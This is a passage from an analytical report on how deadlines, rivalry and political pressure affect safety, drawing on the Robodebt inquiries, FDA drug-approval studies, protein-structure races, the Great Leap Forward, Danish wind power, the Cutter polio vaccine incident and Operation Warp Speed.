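Both royal commissions had political sponsors. When Hanger's report appeared, Prime Minister Tony Abbott said that it fulfilled an election promise to investigate what he called a "policy disaster" (Abbott (2014), in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Programme*), which had happened under his opponents. Nine years later, with the parties' positions reversed, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia) described the Robodebt inquiry as a key election commitment of the Labor government. Political motives affect which failures get a royal commission and which questions go into its terms of reference, but they don't make the findings false. The Canberra Times' *Risky business* notes that three earlier reports had covered much the same ground as Hanger's.

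The findings about individuals are the least secure. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a separate body that investigates federal officials. The Commission questioned more than 40 witnesses, including all six. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), finds that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues in another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report clears the other four of corruption. They include Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the Department of Human Services. The Commission did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to it could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

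This only partly conflicts with the royal commission's findings. Holmes found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to make an obvious inquiry, a finding he rejected (The New Daily, *‘Gross betrayal’*, 2023), but a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt. The findings on another official, Catherine Halbert, are harder to reconcile. The royal commission found that she had knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect, while the later investigation cleared her of corrupt conduct. Careful investigators with much the same documents can evidently disagree about what someone intended. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the anti-corruption body for hearing witnesses in private, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

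Looking for someone to blame can also distort an inquiry's explanation of what went wrong. Witnesses who may lose their careers have reason to stress that they didn't know, or that someone else was responsible. An inquiry that concentrates on their honesty may give less attention to ordinary causes, such as a savings estimate that nobody had time to check. The two royal commissions avoided this better than most. Hanger insisted that there were multiple causes, and Holmes's recommendations deal largely with procedures.

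The most important limit of this evidence is that the inquiries examined only programmes that had failed, with no comparison group. Holmes's staff obtained more than 958,000 documents, and a search that large would probably find a warning about almost any programme. The package that contained Robodebt was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio that year. No royal commission has examined the other 50, so we cannot tell how many of them also went to Cabinet in a hurry, over a lawyer's objection, and then worked as intended.

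## Statistical studies of deadlines, rivalry and political ambition

To estimate how far pressure raises the risk of harm, researchers need to compare the outcomes of many similar decisions made under different amounts of pressure. The inquiries into home insulation, the 737 MAX and Robodebt can't provide that comparison, but drug regulators, structural biologists and the provincial governments of Mao's China have all left suitable records.

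These studies are hard to interpret mainly because nobody assigned the pressure at random. A drug that a regulator approves just before a deadline may have been riskier to begin with, and rival laboratories may cluster on a protein that is unusually hard to study. The reliability of each result depends mostly on how well the researchers dealt with this problem.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

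The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. Until 1992 it faced no real time limit, and drug companies and patient groups complained about the delays. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to finish 90 percent of its reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for other drugs, reduced to ten months after 1997. If the FDA missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

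*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. The table shows how likely reviewers were, relative to a common baseline, to approve a standard drug in a given month if it was still under review.

| Deadline in force | Tenth month | Twelfth month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
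| 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| 10 months | 7.8 | 3.8 |

When the deadline moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, the rush of approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain except by the deadline. For priority drugs, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it became much less likely again after the deadline.

To see whether the rush affected safety, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved under the deadlines. They compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, using the odds ratio for withdrawal, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. A group's odds are the number of its drugs that left the market for safety reasons divided by the number that did not.

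- **Safety withdrawals:** the odds were 6.92 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline.
- **New black-box warnings**, the most serious kind on an American drug label: the odds were 3.27 times as high.

If 2 percent of the other drugs were later withdrawn, for example, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12 percent of the last-minute drugs were withdrawn. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, and from about 1.2 to 8.7 for black-box warnings. Both intervals are wide but lie above 1, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

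The likely mechanism is rushed labeling. Reviewers and companies settle a drug's label, including its doses and warnings, at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush this step. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers, but there is only weak evidence that reviewers skipped committees most often just before a deadline. If hurried labels are the main problem, a few more weeks of work could prevent much of the harm without keeping any useful drug off the market.

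### Disputes over the deadline effect

This research has been controversial since Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the first version, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple of the FDA disputed its findings in a letter to the journal that year. The 2012 study covers a longer period and checks the result in several ways, including matching drugs approved just before their deadlines with similar drugs approved at other times.

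Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. Reviewers probably approve the most straightforward drugs early, so the drugs still waiting as the deadline approaches may include more of the troublesome ones. But the comparison group also contains drugs that missed their deadlines, which probably included some of the most difficult cases. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

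The strongest evidence against the deadline effect is *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). In an internal FDA database of 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards, they found no link between when a drug was approved and whether it was later withdrawn or given a boxed warning. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee these problems from the data available to them.

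The FDA had a stake in this result, but the small numbers are a bigger reason for caution. Only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn. If the FDA had approved half of the drugs just before a deadline and haste doubled the risk, we would expect about seven withdrawals among those drugs and four among the rest, a split that could easily happen by chance. The sample also leaves out drugs submitted in the first five years of the deadlines, when reviewers had the least practice working under them. So the study is good evidence against a very large and lasting effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

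In a separate study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, Downing and colleagues did find a moderate effect. They followed all 222 novel medicines the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and 32 percent later had a safety problem serious enough for official action, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017). Medicines approved close to a deadline had such problems at 1.9 times the rate of other medicines. But medicines the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the others.

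Last-minute drug approvals are less safe, while very fast reviews are safer. This is probably because a review can be quick when the application raises few doubts, whereas a reviewer who approves a drug in the last week may have run out of time to settle them. Total review time is therefore a poor measure of haste. Researchers studying any technology face the same problem if they compare only how long projects took.

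Deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals and probably caused some additional safety problems. A doubling of the risk seems more plausible than a sevenfold increase.

### Rushing before holidays and month-ends

Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected several thousand approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month. In the United States, 45 percent more fell after the twentieth than in either the first or second ten days, a gap far too large to be explained by some months having a thirty-first day.

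Drug approvals jumped in the week before Thanksgiving in America but not in other countries, and before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in America or Europe. Legal deadlines can't easily explain this pattern, because they run from the day a company applies. Budgets can't explain the American surge in December, because the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a break.

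Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. That figure roughly averages an American estimate of about 23 percent, whose confidence interval starts at roughly zero, and a more precise European estimate of about 18 percent. Drugs approved at the end of a month showed a clear increase of about 24 percent in America and an uncertain increase of about 8 percent in Europe.

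There are two obvious alternative explanations, and the study tests both:

- **Regulators might save the hardest cases for December.** But December drugs were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in how they work on the body.
- **Companies might time risky applications for a lenient December review.** Cohen and colleagues worked out when each American review was due. Drugs due in December caused no extra adverse effects, while drugs actually approved in December did.

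The problem also got worse when December was busier. In the United States, when December's share of the year's drug approvals rose by 9 percentage points, reports of adverse effects per drug approved that month rose by about 10 percent.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of harm, which relies on reports of adverse effects. Drug companies must pass on the adverse effects they learn of, but reporting is voluntary for patients and most doctors. Popular drugs also attract more reports because more people take them. The American results hold up when the researchers adjust for the size of each drug's market, but a report shows only that somebody suspected the drug of causing harm.

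This matters for the study's estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The calculation starts with 77 December approvals a year and 1,200 adverse-effect reports for a typical drug. An extra 20 percent comes to about 18,500 reports, and 7.6 percent of American reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raise the total to as many as 9,000. But a patient who dies while taking a drug may have died of the disease, so the drugs may not have caused all of these deaths. Many adverse effects also go unreported, which would make the estimate too low.

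The study suggests that governments can't remove the rush just by abolishing legal deadlines, because people create their own. Cohen and colleagues propose capping the number of drugs a regulator may approve in one month, or looking again in January at drugs approved in the December rush. A second look would add only a few weeks to the wait, which seems worthwhile if even part of the estimated harm is real.

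### Scientific races and the quality of protein structures

Competitive pressure is harder to study than deadlines because firms rarely reveal whom they are racing or how careful they are. Structural biology is an exception. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Its dates show when two teams were working on the same protein, and its scores, which researchers can't manipulate, measure how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data.

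Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to test whether rivalry makes science worse. They estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure was likely to attract, using only facts that researchers would have known before they started. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

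Extra time improves a protein structure in two ways. A team first grows crystals of the protein to examine with X-rays, and by adjusting the temperature or acidity it may get larger, more regular crystals that give clearer data. It then builds a model of the protein and corrects it against the data until the fit seems good enough. A team that fears a rival can stop early at either stage.

In Hill and Stein's model, the value of a finished project is its potential multiplied by its quality. The first team to publish gets a larger share of the credit than the second. Each team chooses how long to work without knowing how far along its rival is.

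Suppose one more month of work would raise a structure's quality from 80 to 88 percent of what is possible. The winner gets full credit and the loser gets half. Against an equally fast rival, taking the extra month cuts a team's chance of winning from 50 to 20 percent.

| | Publish now | Work another month |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is certain | 0.75 × 80 = 60 | 0.60 × 88 ≈ 53 |
| 20 percent chance of a rival | 0.95 × 80 = 76 | 0.92 × 88 ≈ 81 |

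The first number in each calculation is the team's expected share of the credit. A team should publish now if it is sure it has a rival, and keep working if it probably has none. The protein's importance would multiply all four results by the same amount, so it affects the choice only by attracting more teams. A researcher with no rivals would take as much care over a famous protein as over an obscure one.

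Losing a scientific race still brings some reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, although the winners got more attention. Rivalry evidently makes people hurry even when the losers get part of the reward.

### Researchers outside the race

Important proteins might also be more difficult, in which case their structures would be worse even if nobody was racing. Hill and Stein tried to control for difficulty directly, and this barely changed the results, but their controls may have missed some of what makes a protein difficult.

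Structural genomics groups provide a better test. Governments fund them to map a wide variety of proteins so that later researchers can solve others more easily. Only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80 percent of other researchers' structures, so these groups have much less reason to fear a rival. Quality fell less steeply with importance in their work than in other researchers' work. Difficulty alone would have produced an equally steep fall in both, which suggests that competition causes at least part of the difference.

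This comparison assumes that important proteins are harder to the same degree for both kinds of researcher, which might not be true because the publicly funded groups choose proteins for a different purpose and could avoid the hardest ones. Hill and Stein therefore also surveyed scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive an imagined project was. Scientists who read about a more competitive project expected to work faster and run fewer checks. Because of the random assignment, differences in difficulty can't explain this result, but people don't always do what they say they would. The archive and the survey have different weaknesses, so together they make a strong case.

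Other researchers eventually restored most of the lost quality by depositing better structures of the same proteins. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving rushed structures, enough for 19,000 to 55,000 replications at a typical cost of about $120,000 each. Careful first attempts would have been cheaper. Researchers could correct the mistakes because the archive made them visible, but people who fly on a rushed aircraft can't rely on someone redoing the work later.

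### China's Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward was a far larger case of haste, driven by political pressure. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government set out to make China an industrial power within a few years. It merged the country's farms into about 26,000 huge communes and promoted new methods nationwide, with little or no reliable testing:

- **Deep ploughing.** Farmers dug down a metre or more in some places so that crops would grow deeper roots. This often buried the fertile topsoil under poor subsoil.
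- **Close planting.** Farmers sowed several times the usual amount of seed. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko had taught that plants of the same species don't compete with one another. They do, and the crowded crops withered.
- **Backyard furnaces.** Around 90 million people made steel in small furnaces, often by melting down tools and cooking pots. About 3 million of the 11 million tonnes of steel that China claimed for 1958 was useless, and crops rotted because the people who should have harvested them were making it.

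Local officials misled the government by faking the results of demonstration plots. In August 1958 newspapers reported a rice yield in Hubei equal to more than 270 tonnes a hectare, about a hundred times a normal crop. Officials could produce such records by moving ripe plants from several fields into one. A small-scale test is worse than no test if the people who run it are rewarded for good news.

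The national figures were false too. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 and later revised it to 200 million. The harvest fell to 170 million tonnes in 1959 and about 144 million in 1960. Yet the state took about 40 percent of the 1959 harvest to feed the cities and pay for imports, up from a quarter in 1957, and many villages had too little left to eat.

Defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the policy in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against other critics, so officials who had started to correct the worst mistakes went back to them. The government began a full retreat only in 1961, when it imported grain, returned private plots to farmers, closed the communal kitchens and sent about 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million.

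*The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005) estimates how much different causes contributed to the collapse in China's grain output. It attributes about 33 percent of the fall to moving workers and other resources from farming to industry, and about 28 percent to the state taking so much grain that farmers were too weak to work properly. Bad weather also contributed, but government policy caused most of the fall.

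### Did ambitious officials take more grain?

The famine was much worse in some provinces than in others. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), Kung and Chen asked whether officials' career prospects explain the difference. Some provincial leaders were full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and others were alternate members, who had less status and power. Alternates had more to gain by impressing Beijing because they could hope for promotion to full membership, while a full member's next step was the Politburo, which very few people ever joined.

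Kung and Chen compared how much grain each province handed over beyond a normal level. This excess was about 3 percent higher in provinces run by alternates, and the difference was associated with about 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people. They calculate that political rank explains about 17 percent of the excess death rate, which in a famine on this scale would be millions of deaths. These figures imply a total excess of about 6.6 deaths per thousand, most of which had other causes.

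Yang, Xu and Tao (2014) challenged this account in *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?*, putting more weight on officials' political loyalty than on their hopes of promotion. The two motives are hard to distinguish, because a loyal official and an ambitious one would both send Beijing more grain. Rank was also not assigned at random. The party had chosen its full members for their seniority and record, which could also affect how they governed.

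Sichuan fits the career theory poorly. More people died there than in any other province, but its leader, Li Jingquan, had already joined the Politburo in May 1958. This one exception doesn't refute the average pattern, but with only a couple of dozen provinces, a few unusual leaders can change the result a good deal.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's ambition. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, they show that death rates during the famine were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They attribute this to rigid grain quotas. The state took a larger share from productive regions and based the amount on the harvest it expected, so when the harvest failed, it took too much from those regions. Because feedback was slow, planners did not adjust the quotas to the actual harvest until people had starved.

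Rigid quotas and zealous officials probably each made the other more harmful. Quotas based on expected harvests do the most damage when officials exaggerate the harvest, and officials had good reason to exaggerate after Peng's dismissal. The link between grain collection and deaths is well established. It is plausible, but much less certain, that career ambition in particular drove the collection.

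### The costs of haste compared with the benefits of speed

Faster review can do more good than harm. The average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, so patients got new drugs more than a year sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. The estimate of losses leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but total harm would have to be 2.5 times that upper limit to cancel the lowest estimate of the benefit.

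So the deadlines were probably worth having, even if Carpenter and colleagues are right about their effect on safety. But much of the benefit came from ending long delays and from the additional reviewers that the fees paid for, and very little came from finishing difficult reviews in the last few days before a deadline. A regulator could keep nearly all of the gain while giving reviewers more time for drugs they were unsure about.

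The balance is less clear in structural biology, because nobody has estimated the value of getting a structure two months earlier. That value is probably small for most proteins but can be very large in an emergency. Researchers solved the structure of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein very quickly, and vaccine developers relied on the result. The Great Leap Forward brought almost no benefit to weigh against the deaths, since the crops failed and much of the steel was unusable.

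The evidence that pressure lowers quality is strongest for protein research, where the archive, the comparison group and the survey all support it. It is reasonably good for drug approvals, though the size of the effect is disputed. For the Great Leap Forward, the evidence that policy caused the famine is more convincing than the evidence about what motivated individual officials.

No equivalent study of AI releases seems to exist. Such a study would need many comparable releases, a measure of how close each developer's rivals were, and quality scores that the developers couldn't influence. Ideally it would also include capable developers who had no reason to race. These conditions are hard to meet because AI companies release few major models each year and do much of the safety testing themselves, and nearly all the leading developers compete with one another. Researchers could more easily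 start with ordinary software, where companies ship thousands of updates and keep records of the faults that users find afterwards.

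## Fast deployments that lasted, and what set them apart

Wind turbines, the Salk polio vaccine and the Covid-19 vaccines help show what separates fast deployments that lasted from those that failed, because people in the same field under similar pressure made different choices.

### Small and large wind turbines

After the oil shock of 1973, the United States, West Germany and Denmark wanted electricity from wind. The American and German governments favoured large turbines. NASA, which managed the main American programme, went from a 100-kilowatt prototype in 1975 to a 2-megawatt turbine in 1979. The German government paid for Growian, a 3-megawatt turbine with a rotor 100 metres across.

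Ulrich Hütter, an experienced turbine designer, had advised giving the Growian wind turbine an 80-metre rotor and a generator of only 1 megawatt. But according to Wind-Works' *Growian I and II*, the contractor, MAN, wanted the title of world's largest wind turbine and saw itself in a race with the United States. Development began in 1976 and construction in 1981. The project produced one turbine, which ran for only about 420 hours before workers dismantled it in 1988.

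The Danish industry grew out of workshops. Christian Riisager, a carpenter, built a turbine in his back yard in 1972, and the design led to a production run of 72 machines in the mid-1970s. Other small manufacturers, some of which made farm equipment, also used simple designs derived from the engineer Johannes Juul's work in the 1950s. A typical Danish turbine of the early 1980s produced 55 kilowatts, so about 55 of them matched the capacity of one Growian. A fault in any of them could show up within months.

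From 1979 the Danish government paid part of the price of a wind turbine, but only if the test station at Risø, a national laboratory, had approved the model. Owners also published their machines' output and breakdowns. Buyers could therefore see how each model performed as well as how many people had bought it, which makes an information cascade much less likely.

*Bricolage versus breakthrough* (Garud and Karnøe, 2003) calls the Danish approach to wind power "bricolage", meaning building step by step from what is at hand, and contrasts it with the American search for a breakthrough. The American government spent twenty times as much as Denmark on wind research between 1975 and 1988, according to Sovacool (2012). Yet by 1990 Danish companies had supplied 45 percent of the world's wind turbine capacity.

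Danish policy was cautious about the size of each machine, but its funding was quite generous for such a small country. The United States had about 45 times as many people, so those totals mean that Denmark spent more than twice as much per head on research. IAEE, an association of energy economists, published figures of $900 million for American market subsidies and $150 million for Danish ones, which makes Denmark's subsidy more than seven times as large per head.

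Denmark had many other advantages, including strong winds and farmers used to owning machinery, but a comparison within the country controls for most of them. Danish utilities also built large turbines in this period, and Karnøe (2012) judges in *How disruptive is wind power?* that the arrangements for them worked poorly compared with those for the small machines. The large programme had the same wind and government, so the approach itself probably explains much of the difference.

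Hendry and Harborne argued in 2011 that "bricolage" only partly explains how the wind industry developed. According to Hudson's summary of their paper in *(Wind) Power to the People* (2017), tinkerers mattered early on, but beyond a certain point the industry needed science and a lot of money. This is consistent with the Danish record, where manufacturers eventually built multi-megawatt turbines with sophisticated engineering after learning from thousands of smaller ones.

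California rushed to install wind turbines in the early 1980s, when federal and state tax credits rewarded investors for buying them whether or not they worked well. Danish exports were small in 1981 but grew rapidly, and European companies, mostly Danish, shipped more than 2,000 turbines to the United States in 1985, according to Wind-Works' *IV. European Experience*. The federal credit expired at the end of that year and the market collapsed. Vestas, now one of the world's largest turbine makers, became insolvent in 1986 and had to restructure. The technology lasted because Danish manufacturers could turn back to their home market, where sales grew steadily, and continue developing it there.

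### Many small units before large ones

Denmark's path is fairly typical of energy technologies. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, studied the "formative phase", in which engineers experiment with many small units before they build large ones. He measured this phase from first commercial use until new units reached 10 percent of the largest size ever built.

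| Technology | Length of formative phase | Units built |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric power | 40 years | 3,500 |
| Natural gas power | 50 years | More than 400 |
| Coal power | 50 years | More than 775 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 15 to 100 years | More than 1,400 |
| Nuclear power | 10 years | 25 |

The range for wind is wide because people were generating electricity from wind in the 1880s, but the modern industry began in the 1970s. Danish turbines grew very little for two decades. Then, between 1997 and 2002, Vestas's largest model grew from 0.7 to 3 megawatts. Nuclear power is the clear outlier. Its largest reactors grew fivefold in the ten years after the first 50-megawatt commercial unit opened in 1956, and Wilson thinks the resulting complexity helped raise costs and limit the industry's growth.

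In a related article, Wilson (2012) concludes that policies pushing for big jumps in unit size before a formative phase are risky. His data support this only weakly. He chose technologies that had already spread widely, so the sample can't show how often a long formative phase ended in failure. The measure also depends on how large the units eventually became, which nobody knows in advance. Jet aircraft are a counterexample, since Boeing went from the 707 to the much larger 747 in eleven years and large jets stayed in use for decades.

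Bento and Wilson (2016) found that the formative phase averaged 22 years across sixteen energy technologies, but was shorter for those that could directly replace an existing product. Countries can also learn from earlier adopters, as France's reactor programme did from American experience. Wilson found that technologies spread faster in countries that adopted them later, although large units did not arrive any faster there.

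### The Salk polio vaccine, 1955

The first polio vaccine had one of the largest trials in medical history, but it still paralysed children within two weeks of going on sale. Jonas Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had inactivated with formaldehyde, so that it would prompt antibodies without causing disease. In 1954 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity, organised a field trial that vaccinated about half a million children. The analysis took until April 1955 and concluded that the vaccine was at least 60 percent effective, according to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*.

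The government licensed six manufacturers of polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, the day the results came out. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) attributes this speed to political pressure, but the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) attributes it to months of preparation. The Foundation had ordered up to 27 million cubic centimetres of vaccine the previous August to keep the factories running, and government scientists had been reviewing samples and records since January.

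A bigger problem was that the safeguards weakened between the trial and the rollout. During the trial, the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories all had to test every lot. Of the first six lots, the government laboratory rejected two and the manufacturers' tests ruled out two more, so the organisers delayed the trial by four weeks. In April 1955, by contrast, the government released most lots after checking the manufacturers' records. It had completed its most sensitive test for live virus on about half of the lots.

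The trial had also used vaccine only from the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, to keep the product consistent. So although it tested Salk's vaccine well, it did not test vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, one of the four other companies that received a licence.

Cutter's vaccine contained live virus. The inactivation process was supposed to destroy virus at a predictable rate, but AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026) explains that cell debris shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that before the trial, the Swedish researcher Sven Gard had presented evidence that Salk's procedure was ineffective. CDC's *We Were There* notes that the contaminated lots had passed the required safety tests.

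Suppose, with invented numbers, that one dose in 100 contains live virus. A laboratory that tests 50 doses will miss it about 60 percent of the time, yet a batch of 100,000 doses would include about 1,000 dangerous ones. The laboratory would need to test about 300 doses to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the virus.

The government could also have asked for records of the lots that manufacturers had discarded. Manufacturers submitted records only for the lots they wanted to sell, so regulators were unknowingly judging the process by its successes alone. When investigators saw the complete records in May, they learned that live virus had often survived past the expected end of the process.

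Once children fell ill, officials acted very quickly:

- **25 and 26 April:** the Public Health Service received reports of six polio cases in children who had received Cutter's vaccine.
- **27 April:** Cutter recalled its vaccine at the government's request and notified its distributors within an hour.
- **28 April:** the government set up a national unit to track every reported case.
- **7 May:** the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccinations while scientists inspected the factories.
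- **13 May:** officials began clearing vaccine again, starting with Parke Davis's.
- **27 May:** all six manufacturers accepted stricter testing rules.

The cause was unusually easy to identify. Among about 409,000 people given Cutter's vaccine, 17 per 100,000 developed polio within a month, compared with fewer than 1 per 100,000 among nearly 5 million people given other companies' vaccine. In 78 percent of the paralytic cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb. Polio also appeared in vaccinated children in Idaho, where it was not otherwise circulating.

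DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* reports that about 164 people were paralysed and 10 died, while *The Cutter Incident* reports 200 paralysed and 10 dead. Some victims were relatives of vaccinated children and caught the virus from them. But the vaccine remained in use, and reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

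Inspecting the factories and tightening the rules before licensing the vaccine would probably have prevented most of this harm. That work took about five weeks, and polio in the United States usually peaked in late summer, so most children could still have had their first dose before the worst of the season. Supplies would have been smaller, though. In the six weeks after the rules changed, the government cleared only about 1.8 million cubic centimetres of vaccine, compared with 10.5 million released in April.

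The official report's obvious weakness is that the Public Health Service was describing its own mistakes. The agency mentioned a possible problem with vaccine from another company, Wyeth, but found the numbers too small to be conclusive. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that a later investigation linked 37 cases to Wyeth, a finding that stayed confidential. The scare reduced vaccination and contributed to a shift towards Albert Sabin's oral vaccine, which contains weakened live virus and in rare cases causes paralysis.

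### What Operation Warp Speed accelerated and what it kept

Vaccine developers in 2020 were under far more pressure than Salk had been. By 5 February 2021, Covid-19 had killed about 449,000 people in the United States. The government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first due by January 2021. Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* quotes Moncef Slaoui, the operation's chief scientific adviser, as saying that his team had "determined the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't".

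GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress, describes how vaccine companies overlapped steps in development. They combined phases of human trials or ran them at the same time, and some did animal studies alongside human trials. Where they could, they used safety data from earlier vaccines based on the same technology. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and the government took on much of the financial risk.

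All the companies still tested their Covid-19 vaccines on a small number of people before starting large trials. The first two vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, went through full phase 3 trials, which compare large groups of vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Regulators authorised them in December 2020, after the trials showed about 95 percent efficacy and researchers had monitored participants for about two months.

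Early manufacturing is the most instructive of these changes because it greatly shortened the delay caused by waiting for evidence. If a company spends $1 billion on production before the trial ends, and the vaccine has a 50 percent chance of failing, the expected waste is $500 million. In return, doses are ready as soon as the results arrive, and nobody outside the trial receives an unproven vaccine. In the option-value models, the main argument against a pilot is that it delays the benefit. Operation Warp Speed used public money to shorten that delay while keeping the pilot. The polio charity had done something similar in 1954 with its advance order.

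*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) argues that the programme's main innovations were organisational, and that long regulatory timelines are therefore a choice. This is partly right, but the programme also benefited from years of earlier work on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, so the ten months from genetic sequence to vaccine understate how long the technology took to develop. It also had funding that few ordinary products could attract. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* puts the government's spending on development and advance purchases at more than $18 billion.

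The programme was also slower than its targets. GAO reports that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a third of what the two authorised manufacturers were due to provide by the end of March. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the programme for being temporary, reactive and limited to Covid-19, so the capacity it built did little to prepare for the next disease.

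### Pausing one product without ending the programme

Two months of monitoring could not detect very rare harms. Regulators authorised the Janssen vaccine in February 2021 after a trial that gave it to roughly 20,000 people. By the rule of three, a trial of that size that finds no cases of a harm can rule out only risks above about 1 in 7,000. On 13 April, after nearly 7 million doses, the CDC and the FDA recommended a pause because six recipients had developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot.

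The risk of clots turned out to be about 7 per million among women aged 18 to 49. A trial would have needed about 430,000 women of that age to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, so no realistic trial would have found the risk. Surveillance after authorisation detected it, and the FDA and CDC lifted the pause after ten days with a warning about the clots. Vaccination continued during the pause because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were available.

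According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's summary of the model behind that decision, resuming use among all adults would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths over six months and cause about 26 cases of clotting. Every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent six deaths and 297 hospital admissions and cause about seven clotting cases. The case for resumption was therefore much weaker for younger women, especially as many of them could have another vaccine. In 2022 the FDA restricted the Janssen vaccine mainly to people who couldn't or wouldn't take the alternatives.

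Covid-19 vaccine production also had a near repeat of the Cutter incident. In March 2021, workers at a contractor's plant in Baltimore contaminated enough Janssen vaccine for about 15 million doses with an ingredient of another company's product. Quality checks caught the mistake. The FDA had not yet authorised the plant, so none of that vaccine reached the public. In both episodes, a company working unusually fast made a manufacturing error, but in 2021 the independent check took place before anyone was injected.

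### The cost of restraint

Slow deployment also does harm. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at valuable technologies that people pursued slowly or not at all. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three cases:

- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first such vaccine trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.
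- **Nuclear power** faces bans or expensive safety rules in many countries, at a cost that can reach tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in a single country.
- **Geoengineering**, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Opponents have blocked even small experiments.

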